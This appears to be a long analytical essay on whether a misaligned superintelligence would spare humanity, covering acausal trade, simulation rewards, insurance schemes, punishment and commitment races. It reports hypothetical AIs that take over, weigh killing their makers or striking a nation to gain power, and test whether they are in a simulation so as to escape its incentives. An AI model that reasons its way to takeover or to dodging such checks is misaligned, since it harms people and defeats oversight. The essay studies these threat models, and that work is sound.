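An AI that follows causal decision theory would not join in acausal trade, because its choice has no effect on agents it cannot reach. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Oesterheld cites a survey about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already predicted your choice and acted on the prediction. About 30% of professional philosophers favoured the answer that causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% favoured the rival answer.

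A causal decision theorist might have reason to change how it decides. If it expected someone to copy it tonight and make it play against the copies tomorrow, it should commit now to cooperating, because its commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. But a commitment made today cannot change agents on the other side of the universe whose reasoning does not derive from its own, so the theorist would still ignore them.

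An AI might cooperate even if it was unsure which decision theory was right. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports the evidentialist's wager, an argument by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues. If evidential decision theory is right, an agent's choice is tied to so many others that far more is at stake, so even a small chance that the theory is right could determine what the agent should do. An AI that gave the theory a 1% chance should spare humans if the expected gain under that theory was more than 100 times what it gave up. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* expresses reservations about using the wager when the chance is extremely small.

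### Policies that depend on a prediction

Acausal trade is an exchange of favours between agents who never interact, each acting on a prediction of the other. Correlation can give the AI evidence about distant agents even if none of them has a policy towards it, but acausal trade requires such a policy. For example, a civilisation that wanted to protect helpless species could decide to make paperclips for any paperclip-loving AI that it predicted would spare its makers, and none for one that it predicted would kill them. It could also threaten to make something the AI hated, although an AI might refuse to give in to threats.

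The predictions need not be very accurate. Let R be the reward as a share of the AI's own resources, and C the share that the AI gives up by sparing humans. Let D be how much more likely the civilisation is to reward an AI that spares its makers than one that kills them. The AI does better to spare humans if

D × R > C

If the reward is a millionth and the AI gives up a billionth, D only has to exceed one in a thousand. But the civilisation must predict how an AI it has never observed will behave, pick it out from all the AIs that might exist, and care enough about the AI's makers to provide the reward. It might make the prediction by running simulations, and finding a suitable partner could take considerable resources.

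Each side must also predict the other's prediction of it, and this could go on forever if each fully simulated the other. FairBots avoid this by proving things about each other, and distant agents might be able to reason about each other similarly.

Researchers disagree about whether acausal trade and ECL are different. Oesterheld suggests that superrationality can be seen as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents are so alike that they do not need to model each other in detail. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* preferred to classify acausal trade as a special case of superrationality. He argued that an agent relying on correlation must also reason in circles, because it has to check that thinking about the correlation does not break it. For example, an agent that acts on ECL may lose its correlation with an otherwise similar agent that has not heard of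 ECL.

Another participant saw at least a practical difference between acausal trade and ECL. Detailed knowledge of the other party helps an acausal trader but can destroy the correlation that ECL depends on. As a superintelligence learned more about distant minds, it might therefore find trade easier and correlation less useful.

### Norms that civilisations might work out alone

A civilisation could ask what almost every reasoning civilisation would agree to and act accordingly, instead of looking for individual partners to trade with. The term "acausal normalcy" describes norms that civilisations might adopt this way without meeting. The idea's proponent thinks moral philosophy is already a rough attempt to find these norms, and expects norms about respecting boundaries to be among the most widely shared. Under such norms, people should ask before entering someone's home, and civilisations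 should get each other's consent before visiting. An AI that killed its makers and took their planet would clearly break a norm of this kind.

However, the proponent strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and warns that the norms will not solve AI safety. One commenter thought powerful beings' norms would carry more weight, because a being that knew it had no equal would probably have no interest in acausal cooperation. Powerful beings might then agree to respect each other's borders while leaving each free to treat weaker beings as it liked.

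Under vertical reciprocity, the strong are kind to the weak as insurance against those stronger still. Its advocate argues that cooperating with weaker agents is the best long-term strategy for every rational agent. He says an alliance that protected the weak would be open to more members than any other, and an AI could join by working out the alliance's rules and following them, even before it had met another member. At first the alliance would focus on gaining strength and would keep weaker civilisations safe in small "islands".

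Commenters doubted that all powerful civilisations would adopt this norm. One imagined two civilisations that started as equals, one making room for weaker neighbours and the other taking whatever it could, and did not know which would win when they met. He added that including some members could take more effort than they would ever give back. Another compared the AI to a lion that eats the last gazelle because it has never seen a dragon. The advocate answered that the universe is 13.8 billion years old, so the AI should worry about stronger civilisations it has not seen.

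The advocate's case is weak where it assumes that the largest alliance will be the strongest. Humans would add almost no power to an alliance of superintelligences, so an alliance that admitted only the strong could match one that included humans. But protecting humans would hardly weaken an alliance either. A civilisation that gave up a billionth of its resources to protect them would be at almost no disadvantage, so competition would neither eliminate protectors nor favour them. Whether the strong protected the weak would therefore depend mainly on what the strong valued.

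### A commitment to oppose misaligned AIs

*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes that humanity try to bring punishers into existence, including among civilisations that have not yet arisen. Humans would broadcast what they know about giving AIs their makers' values, together with a promise about how a successfully aligned AI from Earth would behave. It would fight any misaligned AI it met, and share the universe with any aligned AI whose makers had made the same promise. It would also oppose aligned AIs whose makers had heard the promise and declined to make it, because those makers would benefit from deterrence without contributing to it.

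If enough civilisations made this promise, a misaligned AI from Earth would have reason to expect enemies. It might then change its goals to include some of what humans wanted. The proposal assumes that an AI's resources grow with the cube of its age, and that its chance of winning a war is proportional to its resources. An AI twice as old as its opponent would have eight times the resources and a one-in-nine chance of losing. At ten times the opponent's age, that chance falls to about one in 1,000. Even if the AI saw only a 1% chance of such a war, its risk of losing one would be about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the billionth it would give up by leaving Earth intact. This calculation ignores any advantage that defenders have, which could make the war so destructive that the promise to fight it would not be credible.

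By its own account, the proposal may not be feasible. Radio signals from Earth are expected to remain legible for only a few hundred light-years, and explaining AI alignment to aliens might require help from an already aligned AI. Even if humans could not send the message, their promise would still be some evidence that other civilisations had made the same one.

This fallback relies on correlation among evolved species that have not yet built advanced AI, where Finnveden thinks the case for ECL is stronger than it is between such species and misaligned AIs. These species are in similar positions, and each has reason to want something to deter its own AIs. If their correlated decisions led many of them to build AIs that defended other species, those AIs could make contact with an AI that turned on its makers and punish it, which would matter even to a causal decision theorist. But humanity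 has not yet promised to build such defenders, and an AI on Earth could take that as evidence that other species haven't either.

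## Rewards offered through simulations

A civilisation that will never meet the AI could influence it by rewarding simulated AIs that spare their makers. This could work even on an AI that follows causal decision theory, because if the AI is in a simulation, its own conduct would cause the reward.

Rolf Nelson posted the earliest known version of the idea on an online forum called SL4 in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". An AI is captured if it behaves as it thinks its simulators would want, whether or not it has any. Matolcsi turned the idea into a specific proposal, and Nate Soares and others argued with him about it at length.

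### Ten planets for one

The proposal starts from a civilisation like humanity that succeeds in building a superintelligence with its own values, and goes on to settle a large part of the universe. It then spends a little of what it has gained as follows:

1. It simulates many worlds that are about to build advanced AI. If computer simulations were not convincing enough, it could use real planets surrounded by fake stars.
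2. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the civilisation watches what it does.
3. The AI passes the test if it prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves humans unharmed, and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it is capable enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
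4. An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe, which it can use as it likes provided it does not torture anyone. An AI that fails can expect at most a computer to run on.

An AI on the real Earth would receive no reward. It would spare humans because it could not rule out being one of the simulated AIs. Once it had changed its code to stop itself from harming people, it could go on to conquer the rest of the universe. As it expanded, it would become more confident that its world was real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much, but the change would still prevent it from harming people.

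The civilisation could also vary the reward by outcome, which partly solves the problem of an AI that keeps records of people and kills the originals. Matolcsi would offer two planets if the AI left only some people alive, or kept everyone only as uploads. He would reduce the full reward for each person it killed while taking power.

### The break-even point

Let p be the AI's chance of being in one of these simulations. By sparing humans, it gains ten planets if it is in one and loses one planet, Earth, if it is not. It does better to spare them if

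10 × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11

A chance of just over 9% is therefore enough. For a reward R and a loss C, the chance must be greater than C/(R + C).

A reward of ten planets would be far too small if looking after people also slowed the AI down, since even a month's delay would put more than ten billion stars out of its reach. Matolcsi accepts this and would offer a larger reward. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach, even if it were competing with aliens for territory. A reward of a ten-millionth would be ten times that loss, so the AI would still need only a 1 in 11 chance of being in a simulation to make looking after people worthwhile.

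Running more simulations would raise p, but that by itself makes no difference to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are. Suppose that one civilisation in 100 succeeds in controlling its AI, and that it runs ten simulations and offers ten planets in each. If all the AIs spare their makers, the 99 real ones give up one planet each and the ten simulated ones gain 100 in total. Offering all 100 planets in a single simulation would give the same result, although an AI's chance of being in a simulation would fall from about 9% to 1%.

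Several commenters made this point, and Matolcsi agreed. He would still run many simulations, in case the first AI to take over judged its situation by counting how many AIs like it were simulated. For any other AI, the offer depends on how often civilisations succeed and how much the successful ones give.

### An AI that cannot yet tell

Soares (2022) argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that an AI would recognise the real world when it reached it. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, so the AI could set itself a problem that only an enormous computer could solve, such as factoring certain very large numbers. It could also trade on the world's stock markets. Simulators might find it very hard to fake the markets' response to a superintelligent trader without simulating the brains of everyone involved.

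Soares was discussing simulations run by people with roughly today's technology. Matolcsi agrees that those would not fool an AI, but thinks a civilisation with many galaxies could fool one that had only just taken over one planet. The civilisation could tamper with the AI's senses and even its reasoning. The AI would not know how much computing power existed outside its world, or whether the same laws of physics applied there. The rules also forbid the AI to investigate, so if it began building a planet-sized computer to test its surroundings, it would be disqualified at once.

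The AI may find it harder to bind itself in time. To make a lasting change to its own goals, it must solve the problem that its makers failed to solve when they built it. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed. But it might have to become more intelligent to change its goals, and might then discover that its world was real before it had finished.

One reader pointed out that the AI could keep people alive until it could tell whether anyone would reward it, then kill them if nobody would. Another replied that most of what the AI loses by sparing people is lost early on. It would have little left to gain by killing them later, though that might still be enough for an AI with no other reason to spare them.

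The reward does not protect people whose deaths would help the AI take power. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might launch a nuclear attack on the United States if this improved its chances, since a few planets are trivial compared with the universe. He expects it to spare countries that pose no threat. He also thinks it quite plausible that an AI would refuse to trade a visible planet for a reward from unseen simulators.

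### Other simulators with other wishes

An AI that took simulations seriously might still not expect its simulators to care about humans. The simulators might prefer to reward it for making corkscrews, as Soares suggests, or for being good at achieving its own goals. He thinks it is wishful thinking to assume they would reward kindness.

Matolcsi argues that humanity's descendants have an unusually strong reason to simulate Earth at this point in its history. Some of them might remember fearing for their families. He published the proposal partly so that an AI could read it and conclude that people in more successful civilisations had made the same plan.

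One commenter suggested that a misaligned AI that had conquered the universe might also run simulations of its own early days, so many that a young AI would almost certainly be in one of them. But if an AI in those simulations would gain nothing by either killing or sparing people, they would not change its decision. Sparing humans would still be worthwhile if the AI thought it was at least a tenth as likely to be in a human-run simulation as in the real world.

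The decision would change if the conquering AI rewarded young AIs for killing their makers. Matolcsi expects humans to offer more, because they care about Earth in particular, while to most AIs it is one planet among many. This is a good reason to think few simulators would offer much for human deaths, but it does not apply to an AI that thinks living humans might build a rival.

Matolcsi had hoped for a better bargain with an AI that wanted only to survive. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI with human values, give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them. Commenters objected that anyone else could make similar offers to such an AI, which would end up giving away everything it had. He came to think this larger bargain was less likely to work.

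### Can the survivors afford it?

Soares shows why a more ambitious offer would fail. Suppose humans ask the AI for half the universe and promise to use their half to simulate the AI many times and reward it with 1% of the universe. The AI would score 1 by refusing and keeping everything, but only 0.51 by accepting, since it would keep half and get back 1%. Matolcsi avoids this problem because he asks for only one planet, and because the reward comes from worlds where humans succeeded without the AI's help.

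Such worlds must then exist. They could be home to other species, or they could be other branches of our own history. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, when a microscopic event has two possible outcomes, both happen, each in its own set of branches. Each branch has a weight corresponding to its probability, so an event with even odds splits the weight equally between its two outcomes.

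Matolcsi quotes an earlier comment in which Soares warned that a 20% chance of survival does not mean that humans survive in 20% of the branches. Someone who knows little about engineering might give a bridge a 20% chance of collapsing, although it will stand in practically every branch or fall in practically every branch. If the task of controlling AI is far beyond humanity, people might survive only where a long series of coincidences went their way. Each coincidence with even odds halves the weight, so 75 of them leave

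(1/2)⁷⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²³, or about 3 in 10²³

Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars. If the survivors handed over all of them, the AI would gain an average of about 0.03 of a star for sparing humans. Soares concludes that the survivors could not secure even one star for the people in the branches that failed.

He chose 75 because it is roughly the point at which the survivors could no longer compensate the AI for leaving people a star. He did not mean it as an estimate. People could survive on much less than a star. For each way of keeping people alive, the table uses the earlier figures to show the largest number of coincidences at which the survivors could still make up for the AI's loss. It assumes that the AI values every galaxy equally.

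| What the survivors spend | Uploads (a trillionth) | Shelters (a month's delay) | Earth left intact (a billionth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-millionth of their resources | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| 1% of their resources | 33 | 29 | 23 |
| Everything | 39 | 35 | 29 |

So if survival took 75 coincidences, even the arrangement needing the fewest resources would be infeasible. But Matolcsi would count more than the survivors whose history matches ours until the last few years. He would include civilisations that diverged from ours 200 years ago, as long as they were similar enough for his own proposal to be evidence that they would make one too. Soares agreed that the odds improve with an earlier divergence, since small changes several decades ago would have led to different people being born. However, survivors that diverged earlier would have many more failed worlds to rescue and less reason to choose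 ours.

Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt also argued that Soares could not consistently believe in such long odds and still think his own work on AI safety worthwhile. Greenblatt supposed that Soares's existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. His birth depended on chance, so such chance events can change the risk by at least that much, equivalent to about 33 coincidences.

Soares replied that it makes sense to work on a problem whose outcome is already settled if you do not know what the outcome is. His best guess was that a doomed humanity would now need more than 75 coincidences, but he had not thought about it in detail. Greenblatt's figure is only a minimum, and he admitted that it would leave little room for trade. At one in ten billion, the survivors would have to give up about a sixth of everything they had to make up for a month's delay, and would not have enough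 to trade for an intact Earth.

Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, tried to avoid the problem by appealing to an infinite universe. It would contain infinitely many surviving humans and infinitely many misaligned AIs, so the two sides should be evenly matched. A commenter answered that each side's bargaining power depends on its weight, and the weights can be very unequal even if both groups are infinite.

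### Which AI should they pay?

Survivors would also have to work out what to offer the AI. Soares commented under his own post that perhaps 1% of humanity's branches survive, while 1% end with an AI making paperclips, another 1% with an AI making giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors cannot easily tell what killed people in the other branches, so they might make paperclips for an AI that wanted obelisks.

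Simulators avoid this difficulty because they can see what the simulated AI wants and reward it accordingly. Matolcsi thinks that survivors who rely on predictions alone could choose at random which kind of AI to reward. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of AI, and half of all civilisations succeed. Each successful civilisation picks one kind and makes ten planets' worth of whatever it wants. One in 100 successful civilisations makes paperclips, the same as the share of failed civilisations that have a paperclip-maker, so the paperclip-makers still gain ten planets for every one they give up.

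Soares then questioned whether the survivors could guess which kinds of AI existed. He compared this to a gas that started in one corner of a box and has long since spread out. One can easily describe a plausible arrangement of the particles, but hardly any plausible arrangement could have come from that corner. Survivors might similarly simulate plausible AIs that no branch had ever produced. If there were 2⁵⁰ plausible AIs for every real one, only about one reward in 10¹⁵ would go to an AI that existed.

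Matolcsi replied that a young AI would be just as ignorant. He imagined only two AIs, one in a simulation and one in the real world. One wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews, and neither can tell which world it is in. Each should give up a planet for a chance of getting ten, even though the simulated AI is not a copy of the real one.

The two men agreed to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide, but Soares withdrew his objection while they were working out the terms. He accepted that simulators could wait until a real alien species was about to launch a misaligned AI and use that as their test, instead of guessing what such an AI was like. He also accepted that AIs should take the offer even if the simulators' guesses were poor, provided the AIs could not use those errors to tell where they were.

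Soares still thought that the disguise was unnecessary. A civilisation near the AI could openly offer it one star in exchange for its makers, then give them a second star to live in. An AI that expected such buyers would only need to save copies of its makers' minds. He calls this "sale to local aliens" and thinks it a more likely future for humans than rescue by their own counterparts. It would not necessarily be a pleasant one, since the buyers might want humans for their own purposes. The sale also requires contact, so it depends on how many civilisations the AI can reach. Matolcsi would still run simulations because they might influence an AI with no friendly neighbours.

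### Would the survivors choose to pay?

Someone who values every planet equally should reject the plan, because it gives up ten planets in one world to save one in another. Soares also suspects that one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, since people can have more fun together than apart, so he thinks the survivors might keep what they have.

Matolcsi found this baffling. Many people would gladly give up a few distant planets to save their friends and children in a world that had failed, and nobody else would have to contribute. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 80 people could together provide a hundred-millionth of it.

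However, nobody can bind those 80 people. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour such a vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his money. The commenter replied that small sums matter little to rich people today because they have already bought most of what they want. But someone who could turn each additional galaxy into something they valued as much as the last might resent even a tiny payment.

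The AI does not need to be certain that the survivors will keep their word. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, an offer twice as large is worth as much to it as a guaranteed one.

Survivors might also object morally to filling simulations with people who are about to lose control of their world. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors from outside, or simulated people with no conscious experience. He cannot use an AI without conscious experience, because a conscious AI would then know that it was not in one of his simulations. He therefore insists that even an AI that fails the test should end up glad to have existed.

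Another commenter asked why the survivors should not use the resources to recreate Earth in their own universe. This might satisfy someone who wanted more human lives to exist somewhere, but it would not help the people an AI was about to kill.

### Insurance against failure

In the same discussion, Greenblatt proposed a mutual insurance scheme that does not rely on humanity's own counterparts. Before a species builds advanced AI, it does not know whether it will keep control, so it would want to join. Members that keep control would reward misaligned AIs elsewhere for sparing the members that built them. The scheme needs no formal agreement if each species, or the AI that shares its values, follows the policy it would have chosen before learning whether it would keep control.

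Greenblatt's example has three species, each with a 50% chance of losing control. Each would give up to a thousandth of its future resources to avoid being killed. If their chances are independent, all three lose control only one time in eight, so belonging to the group cuts each species' risk of death from 50% to 12.5%. Seven such members would bring the risk below 1%. If each had a 90% chance of losing control, it would take 44 members, and at 99% it would take 459.

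The members that succeed must also have enough resources to rescue those that fail. If one in 1,000 succeeds, it has to rescue 999 others, which would take about a millionth of its resources at a billionth for each intact planet. Soares was willing to assume that species like ours, most of them not human, end up controlling about 1% of the universe. They could then easily provide the resources, but he doubted that they would give up so much for strangers.

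He also doubted that the scheme would accept humanity, which he considers reckless. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large throat tumour, whom other people would not let into their insurance pool. Someone might help the smoker out of charity, but he cannot claim that everyone would have insured him before they knew who was ill, because the others can truthfully say that they never smoked.

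Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before he started smoking, and that humanity is still at that stage. Even someone who thinks an AI takeover is 85% likely gives humanity a 15% chance of being one of the members that contribute resources. A species with poor prospects could also promise a larger share of its resources if it succeeded.

Soares compared this to a contract that is void if you read the small print. A competent species could realise that it was unlikely to need rescuing and look for a better policy, such as insuring against its own narrow escapes. If a group of rebels had nearly launched an AI too early, for example, the species could work out fairly precisely what that AI would have wanted and make it an offer. The disagreement is about how a successful species should reason. It has no selfish reason to rescue reckless strangers if it acts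 on what it now knows. It may have one if it follows the policy it would have chosen without that knowledge, though Soares doubts that such a policy would include them.

Adding members helps less if they tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 40% chance that controlling AI is too hard for every member, and otherwise each has a one-in-six chance of failing. Each species still has a 50% risk of failing on its own. Having three members reduces the risk that all fail only to about 40.3%, and no number of similar members can bring it below 40%. Greenblatt expects more than one in 1,000 comparable civilisations to keep control even if the problem turns out to be very hard, which would be enough to cover the rest. Soares thinks it quite possible that a wiser species could succeed where humanity and every species like it would fail.

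Greenblatt made a wild guess that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering, or 20% if Soares was right about the level of risk, assuming that kindness alone would not already achieve most of what insurance would. Soares expected insurance to matter much less than sales to nearby aliens.

Under the insurance scheme, the deterrence argument doesn't need any civilisation to be within the AI's reach, because a simulated AI can receive its reward anywhere, and an AI that values paperclips wherever they are gains from those made beyond its horizon. If members fail independently, a few hundred are enough even if 99% fail. But if their failures are closely linked, thousands of species with humanity's weaknesses would add almost no protection, and the scheme would need at least a few members different enough from humanity to succeed where humanity fails.

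## Whether a rational AI yields to punishment, and what punishers would demand

An AI has an obvious reason to accept a reward for sparing humans. It is less clear that it should give in to threats of punishment, because some decision theorists think a rational agent ignores them. And an AI that did give in would do whatever the punishers wanted, which might not be to spare humans.

### Why ignore a threat?

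In decision theory, a threat is a promise to harm someone that nobody would make if they knew the target would ignore it. Suppose a blackmailer demands 10 points from a target and, if it refuses, can destroy 50 of its points by giving up 5 of his own. He gains only if the target gives in, so if he can predict which targets will, he will threaten only those. A target that always refuses therefore keeps its points.

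However, some blackmailers may misjudge the target or carry out their threats out of spite. If more than one in five would hurt a refuser anyway, a target that refuses loses more than 10 points on average and would do better to give in.

An AI deciding whether to spare humans has much less to gain by refusing. Let U be the chance that some civilisation would punish it even knowing that it ignored punishment. With L as the share of its resources it would then lose, and C as the share it gives up by sparing humans, it still does better to spare them if

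U × L > C

Ignoring threats therefore changes which punishers count, but not the rest of the calculation. Suppose the AI estimates a 1% chance of meeting a punisher that would take everything, and only one such punisher in a million would punish it regardless. U is then one in 100 million, which is still ten times the billionth that the AI would give up by leaving Earth intact.

The best reason to refuse is that giving in may invite more demands. An AI that gave a billionth of its resources to anyone who threatened it would lose everything after a billion threats, and a single blackmailer who knew it would give in could demand far more. In the online discussion *Random thoughts on game theory and what it means to be a good person*, one participant who had never been mugged would hand over the wallet, but would prepare defences if muggings happened all the time. By that reasoning, an AI should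 spare humans if it expects demands to be few and small. The discussion also includes a mugger who controls America's nuclear weapons but still wants only the wallet. Refusing him on principle looks much worse than refusing an ordinary mugger.

### Threat or law enforcement?

Punishing an AI for killing humans is a threat only if the punisher would not punish an AI known to ignore threats. A judge who jails a thief is not making a threat in this sense, because the judge does not drop the sentence on learning that nothing would have deterred the thief.

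Ignoring threats would not protect the AI from a civilisation that wanted retribution for its own sake. In experiments, some people punished unfair players while knowing that the players would never find out, so the punishment cannot have been a threat. A civilisation might also attack the AI to protect itself from something that had already killed one species, and ignoring threats would not prevent that either.

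By contrast, a civilisation that only wants to influence AIs has no reason to act once humans are dead. If it could foresee that this AI would ignore its threats, it would do better to keep its resources.

The hardest case is a civilisation that deliberately makes itself want retribution so that AIs will fear it. By the time an AI meets it, the desire is real. But the civilisation would have had no reason to change itself if it had expected every AI to ignore it, so an AI that refuses threats on principle might hold out and accept the punishment. Holding out makes no sense against a species whose desire for retribution evolved long before it had heard of AI. If an AI could not tell the two apart, even a very small chance that it faced the evolved kind would make sparing humans worthwhile.

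The two sides might also disagree about whether there had been a threat. The AI could say that it would have kept everything if the punisher had left it alone, and the punisher could reply that humans would still be alive if the AI had not harmed them.

### Harm, withheld trade and reward

The objection to giving in to threats applies differently to the three ways of influencing an AI.

| Response | Does it work on an AI that ignores threats? | Main weakness |
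|---|---|---|
| Active harm | Only if the civilisation would do it anyway | It uses up the punisher's resources |
| Withheld trade | Yes, if the civilisation has its own reasons to refuse | The AI may not need the trade |
| Reward | Yes | Somebody must be willing to provide it |

Suppose a trade would bring each side 5 points, but a civilisation sees a 50% chance that an AI which killed its makers will cheat and leave the civilisation 10 points worse off. The civilisation would lose 2.5 points on average by trading, so it refuses out of prudence, and the AI cannot change that decision by ignoring the refusal. If the civilisation instead trusts the AI and refuses to trade only as a punishment, it gives up 5 points. The AI could then offer it 7 points and keep 3, and a civilisation that cared only about its own gain would accept.

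The objection applies least to rewards, because an offer, such as the ten planets that simulators might give an AI for sparing its makers, leaves the AI no worse off than if nobody had made it. But an AI with no wish to kill humans could threaten to do so to get a reward. A civilisation that ignored threats would refuse to reward such an AI. It might still compensate an AI that really would have gained by killing humans, but it would have to work out what the AI had wanted before the AI thought of the reward.

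### Would clever agents avoid a fight?

DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that superintelligences might not always reach a settlement, even though war destroys things that both sides want. A war that leaves both sides worse off may have looked like a good risk to each of them beforehand.

Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of defeating a punisher, and a war would destroy a fifth of the 100 galaxies they are fighting over. Fighting would bring the AI 56 galaxies on average and the punisher 24. Dividing the galaxies according to their chances of winning would give the AI 70 and the punisher 30. But the AI may be unable to prove how strong it is, and the punisher may suspect a bluff. Any division that gives the AI between 56 and 76 galaxies is also better for both sides than fighting, and they must agree on one. Each therefore has a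 reason to commit itself to the division it prefers before it hears the other's demand.

Game theorists call this kind of problem Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Suppose each driver gets 2 points if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 point and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. Holding course is the better choice for a driver who thinks there is more than an 11 in 12 chance (about 92%) that the other will swerve. If both drivers are 95% sure that the other will swerve, both hold course and crash, although each chose sensibly given what they believed.

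One proposed remedy is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones. DiGiovanni replies that this prevents conflict only if nearly everyone adopts the same policy or adjusts to yours. Another agent may refuse to adjust because, like you, it wants to avoid being exploited.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that each side could answer a rejected offer with one that is worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, until they meet in the middle. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, that is confident an aligned AI, Friendly, will back down. If Clippy agreed to the procedure, Friendly would have less to fear from disagreement and might demand more, so Clippy declines. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects mainly to overconfidence that they will.

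In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how haste could make such conflicts more likely. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care how the present incentives came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore control the other. Being first depends on what each side knows, so an agent can win by committing before it learns of the other's commitment. This rewards agents for making permanent decisions while they know very little.

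In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each change their own code to heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks a fair division maximises the product of both sides' gains. The other thinks a fair division gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they are locked into war.

An AI could have the same kind of quarrel with a civilisation that protected the weak, which would call the killing of humans exploitation, while the AI would call any interference bullying. If a young AI resolved never to yield to aliens, it could make itself impossible to deter before it had worked out what it was risking.

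A rational AI with time to think would probably yield to the threat of punishment, since it would gain so little by refusing. It might refuse if it expected one concession to lead to many more.

Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. Bullying is also less attractive if many agents respond to exploitation with anger instead of calculation, because the bully wastes resources on fights and may unite others against it. Evolved species may well respond this way.

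### Punishment can also sustain harmful norms

Even an AI that yields to punishment will spare humans only if the punishers want it to. Jessica Taylor's online dialogue *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* shows how punishment could instead enforce a rule that harms everyone.

It describes 100 prisoners, each with a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of all the dials. Everyone would prefer 30, but every dial is set to 99, and no prisoner can do better by turning down only their own dial.

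This is because they all follow a rule that if anyone chooses less than the agreed temperature, everyone chooses 100 in the next round before going back to 99. A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the average to 98.31 for one round, a gain of 0.69 degrees, but then everyone spends a round at 100 instead of 99. Anyone who refuses to join in the punishment also breaks the rule and causes another round at 100. So each prisoner obeys the rule and helps to enforce it.

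The example illustrates the folk theorem of repeated games. If very patient players repeat a game for ever, they can sustain any possible average outcome that is better for each player than the worst the others could impose. A prisoner who chooses 30 can keep the temperature to 99.3 degrees even if everyone else chooses 100. The prisoners could therefore settle on any temperature from 30 to just below 99.3. *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* notes that the theorem shows that both good and bad outcomes can last, but does not predict which will occur.

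Many readers thought the hot room was too fragile to be realistic. Two prisoners who rebelled together and held out would bring the temperature down to 98.6 even if the other 98 kept punishing them. One reader simulated players who usually kept their current strategy and otherwise tended to switch to whatever had scored well. In all ten runs, everyone ended up choosing 30. But the players began with random strategies, so the simulation does not show how easily they could escape once they were all at 99.

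The prisoners are likely to escape because every one of them would benefit. Powerful civilisations have no such shared interest in protecting humans, since they would gain or lose little either way. A norm of exploiting the weak could therefore be more stable than the hot room, because the people who suffer from it, unlike the prisoners, have no means of changing it.

One of Taylor's characters also argues that adding punishment to a game makes more bad outcomes possible, but no more good ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can guarantee themselves 1 point by defecting. If they are patient, they can sustain 2 points each by refusing to cooperate with defectors. If they could also fine each other 8 points, they might hold a player to −7 and could enforce outcomes much worse than everyone defecting. This is a good argument for withholding trade instead of doing harm, but it assumes that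 the players need each other.

### What a cosmic host might want

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) considers what the most powerful minds might expect of everyone else. By "cosmic host" he means the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, which could be alien civilisations, superintelligences, simulators, gods or a mixture of these.

He thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways it could. If we live in a simulation, someone is running it. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some physical theories imply other universes, and many religions describe powerful beings. A superintelligence that humans build could also become part of a host later. His argument does not require aliens in the observable universe, whose existence he considers far from certain.

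Deterrence depends heavily on which kind of host exists, because a simulator could switch the AI off but a civilisation in an unreachable part of space could not harm it. The chance that some host exists may therefore be much higher than the chance of a host that could punish the AI.

Bostrom suggests that a host could influence an AI it does not control through a form of acausal trade, in which the host predicts how the AI will behave and acts elsewhere according to that prediction. The AI might also come within the host's reach later. A member of the host could want the AI to treat humans well without caring about humans itself, for example because it knows that another member will respond to what the AI does.

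The host's members might come to share norms because advanced societies develop in similar ways, or because they negotiate or predict each other's choices. Bostrom guesses that these norms would favour AIs that are modest, lawful and cooperative. A good "cosmic citizen" could use some resources for its own purposes, but would respect what others wanted and not insist on its own idea of whose interests count most. He compares this to sharing a train sleeping compartment with people who want the window open. You may have reason to respect their wishes even if you are strong enough to close it.

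A misaligned AI that treated humans this way would leave them in peace. But Bostrom mostly advises humans, whom he considers newcomers of lower standing than the host. He warns that it may be wrong to care only about human welfare or to insist that human norms prevail.

He also suggests that the host may want humanity to build superintelligence. Humans know little about cosmic norms and have almost no power beyond one planet, whereas a superintelligence could work out the norms and apply them across a region of space. A superintelligence that fully shared the host's aims would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer this. The host might therefore object more to delays that could become permanent, such as a worldwide ban on advanced AI, than to a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures.

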